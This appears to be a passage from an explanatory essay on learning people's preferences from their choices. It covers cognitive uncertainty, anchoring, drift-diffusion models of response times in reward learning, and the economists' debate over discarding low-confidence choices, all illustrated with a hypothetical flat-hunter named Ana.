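To test the model, Enke and Graeber asked 500 people online to value lotteries, such as a 10% chance of winning $20. For each lottery, participants stated the sure payment they considered equally valuable. On the next screen, they stated how certain they were that the lottery's true value to them was within 50 cents of that amount. Enke and Graeber call the remaining doubt cognitive uncertainty, so someone who was 70% certain had a cognitive uncertainty of 30%. Participants expressed some doubt about 83% of their valuations.

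The more doubt people expressed, the less their valuations depended on the odds. Among people with no doubt, each extra 10 percentage points in the chance of winning raised the stated value by 7.3% of the prize. At 50% doubt, it raised the value by only about 4%. For a $20 prize, the fitted results imply these valuations:

| Chance of winning $20 | Average winnings | Valuation with no doubt | Valuation with 50% doubt |
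|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2 | $5.40 | $7.20 |
| 90% | $18 | $17.10 | $13.60 |

A pull towards a single default, which Enke and Graeber estimated at 40–43% of the prize, could explain why unsure people value long shots more than others do and value gambles with only a small risk less. A learner that treated these valuations as true preferences would instead conclude that unsure people like long shots more and dislike small risks more.

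The correlation alone doesn't show that difficulty causes this pull, so Enke and Graeber made some lotteries harder to evaluate by writing the probabilities as arithmetic, for example (7×6/2 − 11)% instead of 10%. This increased doubt by 45%, and the valuations moved further towards the middle. The lotteries were the same, so different tastes for risk can't explain the change.

The same thing happened when another 500 people saw coloured balls that a computer had drawn from one of two bags and estimated the chance that it had used the first bag. At 50% doubt, their answers were 21 percentage points less responsive to the correct probability than at zero doubt, and the estimated default was 52%.

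Inattention probably does not explain all of this. Comprehension questions and attention checks had already excluded more than half of the would-be participants. Among the remaining participants who expressed some doubt, greater doubt was still associated with flatter answers. Whether a person's stated doubt is a reliable enough sign of error to discount a particular choice is a separate question.

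A bigger difficulty for a learner is that Enke and Graeber have no general theory of where the default comes from. They tested whether people start by treating all possible outcomes as equally likely, which would lower the default when there are ten outcomes instead of two, but the results were mixed. A learner would therefore have to estimate the default separately for each kind of question. Ana's default could be the middle of a rating scale, the district she knows or whichever flat has the largest photograph.

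*Behavioral Signatures of Cognitive Noise* (Oprea and Woodford, 2026) reviews the evidence for the hypothesis that limited mental resources force the brain to represent information imprecisely. On this account, the brain compensates much as a statistician would, by relying more on prior expectations when the information is poor. Biases that look like mistakes may then be the best available response. They can still mislead a learner, because an answer that is sensible given Ana's doubts can be far from what she values.

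Economists and psychologists disagree about how much imprecision explains. In *Noise and Bias*, Alos Ferrer, Buckenmaier and Garagnani (2025) propose that people combine imprecise calculation with simpler rules of thumb, and report two experiments that support this. If they are right, modelling imprecision alone would miss part of the lean. *Noise in Cognition* (2025) challenges the usual statistical treatment of noise because errors in human judgements do not follow a bell curve and are not independent of one another. Averaging many answers therefore works less well than it would if the errors were independent.

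### Why more data does not help

A thought experiment from AI alignment research shows why an unmodelled bias is worse than noise. It draws on a classic experiment in which American students considered whether they would buy a product at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then said how much they would pay. Students with higher digits offered more, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

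Suppose that everyone values a cordless keyboard at $25, and that their answers vary around this figure with a standard deviation of $5. If nobody mentions social security numbers, a learner can average the answers and get as close to $25 as it likes. Now suppose the digits, s, pull each answer a quarter of the way towards them:

answer = ¾ × $25 + ¼ × s + noise

The digits average about 50, so the answers average about $31. With 100 answers, a learner that allows only for noise estimates the value at $31, give or take $1.70. With 10,000 answers, the estimate is still $31, which is wrong, but the margin of error shrinks to 17 cents.

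A more flexible learner would detect that the answers rise with the digits, but two explanations would fit. People might value the keyboard at $25 and be subject to anchoring, or they might really value it more after hearing a higher number. The two explanations predict the same answers and are about equally simple, so neither more data nor a preference for simple theories can decide between them. One possible remedy is to make the learner favour simple accounts of how people decide over simple accounts of what they value. People do have complicated tastes, in food and music for instance, but such a learner could mistake an unusual way of deciding for an unusual taste.

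The argument is convincing when a learner has only the choices to go on, but a learner can also use outside assumptions. For example, a developer can build in the uncontroversial assumption that a social security number doesn't affect what a keyboard is worth. *Controlling for the Compromise Effect Debiases Estimates of Risk Preference Parameters* (Beauchamp, Benjamin and colleagues, 2015) does something similar for the compromise effect, which is people's attraction to the middle of a list. Its model estimates this attraction separately from people's underlying preferences, so the attraction no longer counts as a taste for the options that happen to be in the middle. The model has to assume that a lottery's position in the list doesn't affect its value. That is reasonable for lotteries with stated odds, but less so for flats, since Ana may learn what a fair rent is from the other flats on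 the page.

The usual corrections for noise can do harm if they ignore the lean. Suppose Ana's site uses the correct share of picks that she makes in doubt, 40%, but treats those picks as random. When her true θ is 2, the correction raises the estimate only from 0.44 to 0.76. When her true θ is 0.5, it moves the estimate from −0.19 to −0.31, further from the true value, because it treats the excess of farther flats among her picks as a real preference that noise has weakened.

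Giving the doubtful picks less weight works better, provided the site can tell which ones they are. When the true θ is 2, counting each doubtful pick half as much as an ordinary one raises the estimate from 0.44 to 0.90, and counting each a tenth as much raises it to 1.65. Lowering β to 0.25 for the doubtful picks while keeping it at 1 for the rest has a similar effect, giving an estimate of about 1.5. The estimate stays below 2 however many pairs Ana answers, as long as the doubtful picks still count and the model ignores her lean towards the familiar district.

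## Does a fast choice show a strong preference or a careless one?

To discount Ana's doubtful picks, a learner first has to identify them. The easiest clue to collect is how long she takes, since the site can time her without asking her anything. Psychologists have observed since the 1930s that people take longer to choose between options that are close in value, so a quick answer may show a strong preference. But Ana is also quick when she taps the left-hand flat just to finish, and a learner that equates speed with strength of preference will treat those taps as her firmest opinions.

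### The drift-diffusion model

Most methods that use response times rely on the drift-diffusion model, which psychologists developed to explain both what people choose and how long they take. In this model, Ana reads about the two flats, then gathers evidence for one or the other, perhaps by imagining each journey to work. Her running total of evidence starts at zero and drifts towards the nearer flat at an average rate v, the reward difference between the flats, while random fluctuations push it up and down. She picks the nearer flat if the total reaches the barrier at +a first, and the farther flat if it reaches the one at −a first.

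If the fluctuations have a standard size, two formulas follow:

P(nearer flat) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av))

average deciding time = (a/v) × tanh(av)

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh(av), is close to av when av is small and levels off at 1 when av is large. If the flats are equally good, v is 0 and the average time is a².

The first formula is the logistic choice model with β equal to 2a, so in this model β measures how much evidence Ana wants before she chooses. A higher barrier makes her slower and more consistent.

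Suppose a is 1. At v = 2, Ana picks the nearer flat 98% of the time and takes 0.48 time units on average. At v = 0.2, she picks it 60% of the time and takes 0.99 units, about twice as long.

A learner can recover v by combining her choices with her times. If it records each pick of the nearer flat as +1 and each pick of the farther flat as −1, her average choice is tanh(av). Dividing that by the average time leaves v/a:

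tanh(av) ÷ [(a/v) × tanh(av)] = v/a

For the stronger preference, 0.964 divided by 0.482 is 2. For the weaker one, 0.197 divided by 0.987 is 0.2.

Response times help most when a person almost always chooses the same way. If v doubles from 2 to 4, Ana picks the nearer flat 99.97% of the time instead of 98.2%, a difference that would barely show in 50 questions. Her average response time nearly halves, from 0.48 to 0.25 units. If she picks the nearer flat all 50 times, response times also make a finite estimate of v possible, which choices alone can't do.

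### Preferences without a noise model

The logistic and drift-diffusion models both assume a particular kind of noise, and a wrong assumption can reverse the inferred preference. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in the working-paper version of *Time Will Tell*, give the example of a person choosing between a sure payment of 1 and a one-in-twenty chance of 20. The person's taste for risk varies, and they take the sure payment 60% of the time. The sure payment's advantage in utility is never more than 0.83, but the gamble's can reach 2.31, so the gamble has the higher utility on average, by about 0.05. A model that assumes symmetric noise would infer from the 60% that the person prefers the sure payment.

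The published article, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021), *Time Will Tell*, proves that response times can prevent such mistakes. It assumes only that a larger reward difference at the moment of choice makes the choice faster, and that this relationship is the same whichever option the person picks. Let p be the share of choices in which Ana picks flat A over flat B. Let F_A(t) be the share of her A picks that take no longer than t, and F_B(t) the same for her B picks. She prefers A on average if

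F_B(t) ≤ [p/(1 − p)] × F_A(t) for every t

The condition is that, within any time limit the learner chooses, Ana has picked A at least as often as B. Many quick picks of B would suggest that she sometimes strongly prefers B, and the condition ensures that such moments don't outweigh her picks of A.

In the lottery example, about half of the person's gambles would be faster than any of their safe choices, so the condition fails for the sure payment. It also fails for the gamble, because the person picks it less often overall. A learner using this test would draw no conclusion rather than the wrong one.

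With enough data, the test finds every preference of a person who follows the drift-diffusion or logistic model, and Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that unrelated noise in the response times usually does no harm. But in *Time is Knowledge*, Benkert, Liu and Netzer (2024) report that the test settled slightly more than 60% of the inconsistent choices in an experiment with snacks.

A second theorem uses response times to compare options that the person has never seen together. Suppose Ana has chosen many times between flat A and a reference flat, and between flat B and the same reference flat. She usually rejected the reference flat, so transitivity can't determine whether she prefers A or B. For each pair, the learner finds the response time within which her picks of A or B add up to half of all her answers for that pair. If she picked A in 80% of her answers, this is the time within which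 she made 62.5% of those picks. She prefers the flat with the shorter time. This theorem also requires symmetric noise, and the same link between strength of preference and speed in both pairs.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues tested this on the snack experiment. For each of 31 people, they used only the choices between a reference snack and 17 others to predict the choices among those 17. About 80% of the predictions were right, compared with 74% for a logistic model. For the pairs that could be predicted only from response times, Benkert and colleagues found that about 65% of predictions were right. Accuracy rose towards 100% as the gap between the two halfway times widened. The link between preference strength and response speed probably differs somewhat between pairs, so a learner should trust small gaps less.

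The method has also worked for choices between lotteries. In *Improving Risky-Choice Predictions Using Response Times*, Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani correctly predicted 76% and 72% of new choices in two datasets, while the accuracy of standard models of risk preference was at most 60% and 59%. The advantage disappeared when they predicted exact choice frequencies, which requires a stronger assumption about the noise. Response times may be informative even without the choices. In *Measuring intertemporal preferences using response times*, Chabris, Laibson and colleagues (2008) used them alone to infer how people trade money now against money later.

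All of these tests used response times from real people, so they are better evidence than simulations would be. But the two theorems apply only if people choose between the same two options repeatedly, which few users of a rental site would tolerate.

### Learning from choices and times

An early machine-learning result came from research on bandits, which are learners that use the answers so far to choose the next question. Li and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, gave a bandit a limited amount of a person's time to find the option that person valued most. The bandit divided the average choice by the average response time for each pair of options, then used linear regression to combine the results across pairs.

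They tested it on three datasets of human choices and response times by fitting a drift-diffusion model to each participant and simulating that person's answers to the bandit's questions. In all three datasets, the bandit that used response times made fewer mistakes than the one that used only choices. It also beat a bandit that looked for near ties, where choices are most informative. Near ties take people longer to answer, and a learner doesn't know in advance which pairs are close. The results show how useful response times are if people follow the drift-diffusion model, but they don't test whether people do, because every simulated participant followed it exactly.

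In most data for training chatbots, each comparison appears only once, so a learner can't average the times for a pair. It has to predict the average time from the content of the comparison, and a bad prediction distorts the reward. The obvious training loss is the squared difference between the choice, +1 or −1, and the reward difference multiplied by the predicted time. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, propose a more robust loss, which begins with a rough reward estimate from choices alone:

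[choice − (actual time − predicted time) × rough reward − reward × predicted time]²

Suppose that for some pair the predicted time is 10% too long and the rough estimate of the reward difference is 20% too high. The obvious loss then gives an estimate about 9% too low. The robust loss gives an estimate less than 2% too high, because the two errors affect it only through their product.

Sawarni and colleagues also prove that the variance of a choice-only estimate increases exponentially as preferences get stronger, while the variance of their estimate, which also uses response times, increases much more slowly. By their formulas, with a = 1, a timed choice is worth about seven untimed ones at v = 2, but only about 3% more than an untimed one at v = 0.2. Their loss outperformed both the choice-only loss and the obvious one in tests on synthetic and partly synthetic data, including image preferences.

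The *ResponseRank* method (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) makes weaker assumptions about timing. It uses only the order of the response times, and only within groups of similar comparisons, such as those that one annotator made in one session on texts of similar complexity. It ranks the comparisons in each group from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to produce larger reward differences for those nearer the top. A fixed entry of 0 at the bottom of the ranking also trains the model to give a higher reward to the option the annotator picked.

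Suppose a model predicts that Ana's picks in two comparisons were better than the alternatives by 2 and by 0.5. The method's formula gives the ranking a probability of 46% if she was faster on the first comparison and 14% if she was faster on the second. The model fits the data better when she was faster on the first, with a probability about three times as high, even though her choices are the same. When a group contains only one comparison, the formula reduces to the ordinary logistic one.

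In experiments with simulated response times, *ResponseRank* needed only 61–83% as much data as choice-only training to reach the same accuracy. A test with shuffled times confirmed that the gain came from the information in the times. Its experiment with language models used agreement between annotators, instead of response time, to indicate how strong a preference was, so it offers no direct evidence that annotators' times would help.

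Two papers from May 2026 cover groups of people with different tastes. Suppose 70% of renters slightly prefer flat A (v = 0.5) and 30% strongly prefer flat B (v = −2). Their average preference favours B by 0.25. With a = 1, however, they choose A 52% of the time, so a learner that pools the choices infers that A is better. Dividing the average choice by the average time doesn't solve this, because the result equals v/a for one person but not for a mixture, and here it still slightly favours A.

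Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) solve this problem in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* by weighting each answer according to its response time. They derive the only smooth weighting for which the average weighted choice equals the average v, whatever the mix of tastes. It works even if each person answers only once and anonymously. The method assumes that everyone has the same barrier, which it estimates from the data. On synthetic data and a human dataset of choices between money now and money later, it performed as well as a version that was given the barrier, while the estimate from choices alone remained wrong however much data was used. They note that standard datasets for training chatbots do not yet record response times.

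Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) want a reward model to adapt to a new person from a few examples, without retraining. In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, they prove that a simplified one-layer transformer, a small version of the kind of network behind chatbots, will make wrong predictions for some new people if it sees only their choices. More examples don't help, because average choices level off as preferences get stronger and the network can't correct for this. Including how long each choice took removes the problem in their theory, and it improved predictions in experiments on synthetic and human data. But the problem is specific to the network they analysed, since a learner that fitted the logistic model to enough of a new person's choices could still recover their rewards.

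### Fast guesses

In the drift-diffusion model, a person considers every answer. Suppose instead that Ana guesses on half the pairs, taking 0.1 time units per guess and picking each flat equally often. When v is 2, her average choice falls to 0.48 and her average time to 0.29, so their ratio gives an estimate of v of 1.66. She picks the nearer flat only 74% of the time because random picks always cause attenuation, and an estimate from choices alone falls to 0.53.

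Two other rules treat speed as a measure of strength. One fits the logistic model but weights each choice by 1 divided by the time it took. The other ignores her choices and finds the v that would produce her average time. The table gives the estimates from all four rules, with a = 1. For the speed-weighted rule, we assume that each considered answer takes the average time for its pair.

| Estimate based on | True v = 2 | True v = 0.2 |
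|---|---|---|
| Choices alone | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| Average choice ÷ average time | 1.66 | 0.18 |
| Choices weighted by speed | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Average time alone | 3.4 | 1.7 |

Weighting by speed is worse than ignoring time, because it counts each guess about five times as much as a considered answer when v = 2 and ten times as much when v = 0.2. Using average time alone makes a near tie look like a clear preference. Similar rules are used commercially. Ipsos' *Time to Decide* describes a market-research test in which faster choices raise a product's score because they are taken to indicate greater conviction.

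The ratio does better because fast guesses cancel each other out in the average choice and add little to the total time. If they took no time, the ratio would be exactly right. Slow random picks distort the ratio more. If Ana kept looking at her phone and then picked at random after 1 time unit, the ratio at v = 2 would fall to 0.65, only a little better than the estimate from choices alone.

Guesses affect the halfway times in the second theorem even less. Guesses that fall equally on both flats and are faster than the halfway time don't change it at all, so a learner that ranks flats by halfway times could ignore them.

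Methods that give each fast answer a large influence are more vulnerable to fast guesses. In Echenique and colleagues' formula, with a barrier of 1, an answer after 0.1 units has a weight of 9 and an answer after 1 unit has a weight of about 0.16, so one guess counts as much as nearly sixty slow answers. Even with the correct barrier, the estimate for v = 2 would settle at 1, and would need much more data to do so. *ResponseRank* would put the guesses at the top of Ana's ranking. Grouping by annotator can't prevent this, because Ana gave both the guesses and the considered answers.

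Using response times can also increase the error when guesses favor one option. Suppose that when Ana guesses, she picks the farther flat four times out of five because it is in the familiar district. When the true v is 0.2, choices alone give an estimate of −0.20, and the ratio gives −0.37. Both have the wrong sign, but the ratio makes the false preference look stronger because her guesses were so quick.

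Response times may help remove a bias toward one option if researchers know its direction and can reverse it. Benkert and colleagues tried this with defaults, the options that apply unless a person changes them. About 600 people said whether they would get a Covid-19 vaccine. The default was to have the vaccine in one group and not to have it in another, and a third group had no default. The method assumes that someone with no real preference accepts either default equally fast. It then finds the response time at which data from the two default groups give the same estimate of the share of people who truly don't want the vaccine.

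With the no-vaccine default, 34.2% declined the vaccine, compared with 30.3% with the vaccine default and 33.5% with no default. The estimate based on response times was 33.8%, closer to the no-default figure than the simple average of the two default groups, 32.3%. With about 200 people per group, each share has a margin of error of around six points, so some of this accuracy was luck. When the team resampled the data, the time-based estimate was the closest of three methods in 55% of the samples.

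### Other reasons for a fast or slow answer

Ana spends some of her response time reading, not deciding. If reading adds 0.5 units to every answer, a ratio of 2 falls to 0.98 and a ratio of 0.2 falls to 0.13. Li and colleagues found that including reading time made little difference to how well their bandit found the best option. That makes sense if the delay is constant, because the values keep their order. But annotators who compare chatbot answers may spend most of their time reading, and long answers take longer to read, so a learner could easily mistake the extra reading time for a sign of weak preference.

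The robust loss from Sawarni and colleagues tolerates small errors in the assumed reading time. *ResponseRank* can limit its comparisons to texts of similar complexity. It also uses only the order of response times, which limits the damage from interruptions. Suppose Ana answers 50 pairs in an average of 0.48 units each, then leaves one more open for 24 units while she makes dinner. Her total time doubles and the ratio halves, but a ranking would only place that answer last.

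People also differ in caution, which biases estimates based on choices and estimates based on the ratio in opposite directions. Suppose Ana and Ben both have a v of 1, but Ana is more cautious, so her barrier is 2 and Ben's is 1. Ben picks the better flat in 88% of his choices and takes 0.76 units of time on average, while Ana picks it in 98% of hers and takes 1.93. A learner that assumes a barrier of 1 for both will infer that Ana cares twice as much as Ben if it uses only their choices, and half as much if it uses the ratio.

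One estimate is v multiplied by a and the other is v divided by a, so their geometric mean (the square root of their product) is v for both people. Li and colleagues tested an estimator built on this identity, and it performed less consistently than the plain ratio. But they were trying to find one person's favourite option, and a constant barrier does no harm in that task. The identity is more useful for comparing people, although it still assumes that the fluctuations in their evidence are the same size.

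Another remedy is to adjust for each person's general speed. Benkert and colleagues suggest dividing the time a person takes on each answer by the time they take on a simple background question. This corrects for someone who is slow at everything, but not for someone whose speed changes during the session.

Fatigue can cause such a change. Suppose Ana answers the commuting questions with a barrier of 1 and then, when she is tired, answers the questions about quiet streets with a barrier of 0.5. Her true v is 2 for both. If the learner assumes a barrier of 1 throughout, it estimates the value of quiet at 1 from her choices and at 4 from the ratio. Using her response times would therefore replace an underestimate with an overestimate. *ResponseRank* could limit its comparisons to answers within shorter stretches of the session, but each stretch would then contain fewer answers to compare.

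Habit and ease of comparison can also make choices fast and consistent, even without a strong preference. If two flats are identical except that one costs €5 less a month, Ana will immediately pick the cheaper one every time, though €5 hardly matters to her. We would infer a large v from both her choices and her response times. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues allow for such differences between pairs in their first theorem, which is meant only to identify the better option. They also caution that impulses can affect response times independently of the options' values. A renter who always taps the familiar district without looking at the alternatives could pass their test with no real preference for it.

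A learner can also distinguish fast guesses from strong preferences by checking whether the fast answers agree. In the drift-diffusion model with fixed barriers, Ana's quick answers to a given pair favour the nearer flat exactly as often as her slow ones. Speed therefore doesn't help the learner decide which of her answers to that pair to trust, and is informative only for comparing pairs. In many experiments on questions with a right answer, errors are slower than correct responses, whereas guessing makes errors faster than correct responses. If Ana guesses on half the pairs at v = 2, the answers she gives after 0.1 units are split evenly between the two flats, while 98% of her considered answers favour the nearer one.

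To check whether answers agree, the learner needs repeated pairs or many pairs with similar reward differences. Li and colleagues suggest eye-tracking as another way to filter out inattentive answers, but that requires equipment and consent. Checking for agreement uses only data the site already has, but it works poorly for near ties. At v = 0.2, Ana's considered answers split 60 to 40, and the learner would need hundreds of them to distinguish that reliably from an even split.

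## Does low stated confidence mean a choice should not count?

Response times are only an indirect clue to conviction. Ana's site could instead ask her how confident she is after each choice, and ignore those she made with low confidence. Economists have recently debated a similar rule, because they also have to decide which choices show what people value.

### Choices that economists leave out

Welfare economists study whether policies make people better off, and they usually take people's choices as evidence of what is good for them. But some choices are misleading. If Ana rejects a flat because she misreads a rent of €1,400 as €1,900, we can learn little from her choice about how much she likes the flat. Researchers therefore remove suspect choices and infer values from the rest, which they call the welfare-relevant domain.

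Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, examine how to identify the choices to remove, which they call improvable. They imagine a planner who has the same information as the person, knows exactly what the person wants and calculates perfectly. A choice is improvable if this planner would have chosen differently. An improvable choice need not be a mistake. Ana may sensibly save effort by comparing flats only on rent and commute, even though the planner could find her a better one.

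Removing a good choice is a worse error here than keeping a bad one, because it discards valid evidence, while other tests may still catch the bad choice. A test can therefore be useful even if it misses many bad choices. Governments may also use the results to justify overriding what people chose, so the standard of proof should be high.

Low stated confidence seems a natural reason to remove a choice, since it may be wise to believe people who say they may have chosen badly. High confidence is much weaker evidence that they chose well, because people are often sure of things that are false, so the proposal does not treat it as a reason to keep a choice.

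### Three tests with conflicting results

Bernheim and colleagues compared the confidence test with two others in experiments with more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions. In the main experiment, 999 people made choices such as whether to take a sure sum or a chance of winning $30. The sure sum was always $1 more or $1 less than the gamble's average payment, so a risk-neutral person would take it half the time. Participants took it about three-quarters of the time. Economists disagree about whether such caution over small sums is a genuine preference or an error, and the three tests produced conflicting results.

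The first test checks whether people understood their options. Some participants filled in a table of odds and payments before each choice, and 11% of the tables for gambles contained an error. People took the sure sum more often when their table was correct (75% of choices) than when it was incorrect (67%), so misunderstanding doesn't explain the caution.

For the confidence test, participants rated their confidence in each choice from 0 to 100. About 11% of the choices between gambles and safer options got a rating below 50. People took the safer option in 43% of these low-confidence choices and in 78% of the rest. By this test, taking the gamble looks more like an error than taking the safer option does.

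The third test is whether people behave the same way in a task where that behaviour is clearly wrong. The team replaced each gamble with a guaranteed payment written as a formula, such as 0.5 × $30, so participants only had to pick the larger of two amounts. The amount written as a plain number was larger half the time, but participants picked it 64% of the time. They avoided the formulas much as they had avoided the gambles, so caution about gambles counts as an error under this test.

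Bernheim and colleagues found faults in all three tests. The understanding test missed about a quarter of the wrong answers in the tasks with formulas. In the third test, most of the apparent error was ordinary caution, because many participants wrongly thought that those tasks involved risk. When their tables showed this confusion, they picked the plain sum 71% of the time, compared with 53% when they recognised that both payments were certain.

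Dropping low-confidence choices can also bias what a learner infers. People were less confident after taking a gamble, so this filter removes gambles more often than safe choices. Suppose Ana chooses 100 times between a flat near a planned tram line and one with a smaller but certain saving in time. She takes the tram flat 40 times and feels unsure after 20 of those choices, because the line may never open. She takes the other flat 60 times and feels unsure after six. From all 100 choices, a logistic learner with β = 1 would put the certain flat ahead by ln(60/40), or 0.41. Without the unsure choices, it would put that flat ahead by ln(54/20), or 0.99. The learner would greatly overestimate her dislike of the tram flat, even if she had thought carefully about every choice it dropped.

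### Why people say they are unsure

To find out what low confidence means, Bernheim and colleagues ran a further experiment with 600 people. Each made five choices between gambles and five between certain payments. Participants then looked back at the choices in which they had expressed least confidence, up to three of each kind, and rated how much each of eight reasons had contributed.

| Reasons that suggest a better choice was possible | Reasons that don't |
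|---|---|
| Unsure what the options meant | Couldn't know what the chosen option would pay |
| Hadn't thought carefully about what they wanted | Had more than one view of what they wanted |
| May have applied their own criterion wrongly | Didn't know how they would feel about the outcomes |
| Used a shortcut that may have misled them | Found the options nearly equal |

The team explained each reason with a story about a man called Chris, who doubts his choice between two social events. Participants then matched new stories to reasons in a short test, and 83% got at least three of the four right.

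For choices between gambles, a reason in the right-hand column got the highest rating 87% of the time, and one in the left-hand column 22% of the time (the total exceeds 100% because of ties). In half of these choices, the top reason was that the person couldn't know what the chosen option would pay. For choices between certain payments, a left-hand reason got the highest rating 52% of the time. The same confidence rating therefore means different things in different tasks, so a cut-off that works in one may not work in another.

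The wording of the question made some difference. In another experiment, 349 people answered a more precise question about how certain they were that they had made their best decision given their preferences and the available information. The share of gambles with a top reason in the left-hand column rose to 38%, while the share with one in the right-hand column was still 81%.

The right-hand column contains both good and bad evidence for a learner. Uncertain outcomes, near ties and unsettled preferences all appear there, and the learner can't tell from a confidence rating of 0 to 100 which of these applies.

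### Enke and Graeber's reply

The more precise question came from research on cognitive uncertainty. Bernheim and colleagues showed their paper to two of the economists behind that research, Enke and Graeber, before circulating it. In their reply, *A Note on "When Are Decisions Improvable?"* (2026), Enke and Graeber dispute the claim that people misunderstand the confidence question. According to that claim, people who cite a gamble's risk are reporting doubt about what they will win, not about whether they chose well. Enke and Graeber suggest instead that people cite risk because not knowing the outcome makes the decision itself harder.

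Enke and Graeber tested this by repeating the survey of reasons with 206 people, who made five decisions each and together expressed some doubt about 646 of them. In 49% of those cases, the top reason was again that the person couldn't know what they would get. Enke and Graeber then asked whether people meant only that they didn't know how much money they would get, or that not knowing this made them unsure which lottery they preferred. When not knowing what they would get was the top reason, 74% chose the second answer. With different wording and another 100 people, the figure was 80%.

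Enke and Graeber also looked for signs of difficulty in people's behavior. They used existing data on 948 choices between a sure sum and a gamble, each of which participants had faced five times in a row. The more widely a gamble's payments varied, the more participants switched their answer at least once (a correlation of 0.53). This supports the idea that risk makes choices harder, although people would also switch more if they found the riskier gambles closer in value to the sure sum.

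The 74% makes it unlikely that most people had misread the question. But the follow-up offered only two answers, and the second may have appealed because it gave a better reason for doubting a decision. One of Bernheim and colleagues' results is also hard to interpret. In choices that included a sure sum, they estimate that people were unsure mainly because of the risk 50% of the time after taking the gamble and 26% of the time after taking the sure sum. We would expect this drop if people were thinking about their own winnings. But the sure sum carried no risk, so at least some of the people who took it may have meant that the gamble had made the decision hard. Bernheim and colleagues suggest that these people may instead have forgotten their choice or become tired.

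Enke and Graeber have another argument against misreading. Their earlier work found that people who report more doubt respond less to changes in the odds and drift towards a default. This makes more sense if people doubt their decision than if they only doubt what they will win. However, Bernheim and colleagues found that less confident people responded more strongly to such changes when choosing between gambles. They found the expected pattern only in the tasks without risk.

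The reply also questions the survey, whose list of reasons left out the most obvious one, that the person found it hard to work out which option they preferred. And because people explained their doubts some time after choosing, they may have made up an explanation instead of remembering one.

Enke and Graeber don't defend removing low-confidence choices. They say that, to their knowledge, nobody had proposed cognitive uncertainty as a general detector of mistakes, and that psychologists have long known confidence to be an unreliable guide to performance. Enke, Graeber and Oprea had found that confidence and performance are strongly linked in some tasks and unrelated or negatively related in others. Enke and Graeber accept that their earlier papers were sometimes unclear about this. When they concluded that a certain kind of impatience about money was a mistake, they relied on stated doubt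 and three other kinds of evidence. They add that the confidence test doesn't fail if it classifies caution over small sums as a genuine preference, because economists haven't established that such caution is a mistake.

The two sides also differ over which choices count as improvable. Enke and Graeber describe two people who are unsure about a gamble. One knows their own taste for risk but can't work out which option suits it. The other doesn't fully know their taste for risk and makes the best possible choice given that ignorance. Enke and Graeber say a planner could improve only the first person's choice, because a planner with the second person's information would choose the same way. Under Bernheim and colleagues' definition, the planner fully knows what the person wants, so if that includes their taste for risk, the planner could improve both choices.

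Neither side has shown that low confidence alone is a good reason to ignore a choice. A person can find a gamble hard to judge and still judge it well. Bernheim and colleagues suggest researchers might do better to ask why someone is unsure, and to remove a choice if the person says they didn't understand the options. But they doubt people can reliably report subtler problems, such as using a poor shortcut. Ana's site could at least ask whether she misunderstood a listing, couldn't predict the tram or found the two flats equally good.

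### Confidence, consistency and quality

Even perfectly honest and accurate confidence ratings would not always identify bad choices. Chambers, Masatlioglu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Choice Difficulty*, prove this for a person choosing between two options whose rewards they don't fully know. The person forms an impression of the options, updates their beliefs correctly and picks the option with the higher expected reward. Clearer information changes the impressions they form, and so changes three measures of their choices:

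- Confidence is the probability the person assigns to the chosen option being the better one.
- Randomness is low if the person nearly always makes the same choice when the same situation comes up again.
- Quality is the average reward the person gets from their choices.

The theorem shows that changes in any two of these measures don't determine how the third changes. Quality depends on how much is at stake in each choice, while confidence and randomness depend only on how often the person picks each option or picks the better one.

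Suppose Ana faces one of ten equally likely choices between flats. In nine of them, she would lose 1 unit of value by picking the wrong flat, and in the tenth she would lose 100. If she chooses wrongly only in the tenth, she is right 90% of the time but loses 100 units across the ten cases. If she chooses wrongly in two of the other nine, she is right 80% of the time but loses 2 units.

This explains why the measures can diverge, but it isn't a proof, because the person in the theorem would not err every time on the stake of 100. If Ana's impressions always misled her on that stake and she couldn't tell the ten cases apart, she would do better to always act against them, losing 9 instead of 100.

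Chambers and colleagues give an example that does meet their assumptions. It has four equally likely situations, two with 10 at stake and two with 1 at stake. The person can judge the options in one of two ways.

| | Right when 10 is at stake | Right when 1 is at stake | Right overall | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First way | 49.5% | 90% | 69.75% | 2.925 |
| Second way | 48% | 95% | 71.5% | 2.875 |

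With the second way, the person is right more often. Because their beliefs are accurate, their average confidence equals the share of choices they get right, so it is higher too. Their choices are also less random, partly because they pick the wrong option slightly more consistently when 10 is at stake. But their average reward is lower.

Confidence can also fall when decisions improve. Suppose one flat is certain to be worth 1 to Ana, and another has a 2% chance of being worth 100 and is otherwise worth 0, so it is worth 2 on average. Her confidence is the chance that she has picked the flat that turns out better. If she can't tell which flat is which, she picks at random, with an average reward of 1.5 and confidence of 50%. Once she can tell them apart, she always picks the gamble, which raises her average reward to 2 but lowers her confidence to 2%. A site that discarded her least confident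 choices would discard her informed choices before her random ones.

Confidence here means confidence that the flat will turn out to be better. If the site asked the more precise question of whether taking the gamble was her best decision given what she knows, Ana could answer that she was completely certain. But the theorem also applies when she is unsure of her own taste. She might not know whether she would come to love living by the sea, and take a flat there because she would gain a great deal if she did. This could be a good decision even if she thought it unlikely that she preferred that flat.

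More evidence of the same kind never makes decisions worse on average, but it can make them more random. In one of Chambers and colleagues' examples, two situations are equally likely, and the person makes their most common choice 90% of the time in one and 80% in the other. A second piece of evidence lowers these figures to 81% and 64%, but the person is right more often, 58.5% of the time instead of 55%. So if Ana started to contradict herself more, she might be thinking harder about each pair.

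### When the three measures agree

The measures do move together under some conditions. Leaving ties aside, if a change makes the person more likely to pick the better option in some situations and no less likely in any other, both quality and average confidence rise. If the person was also already right at least half the time in every situation, their choices become less random too. The example in the table doesn't meet the first condition because the second way of judging is less accurate when 10 is at stake.

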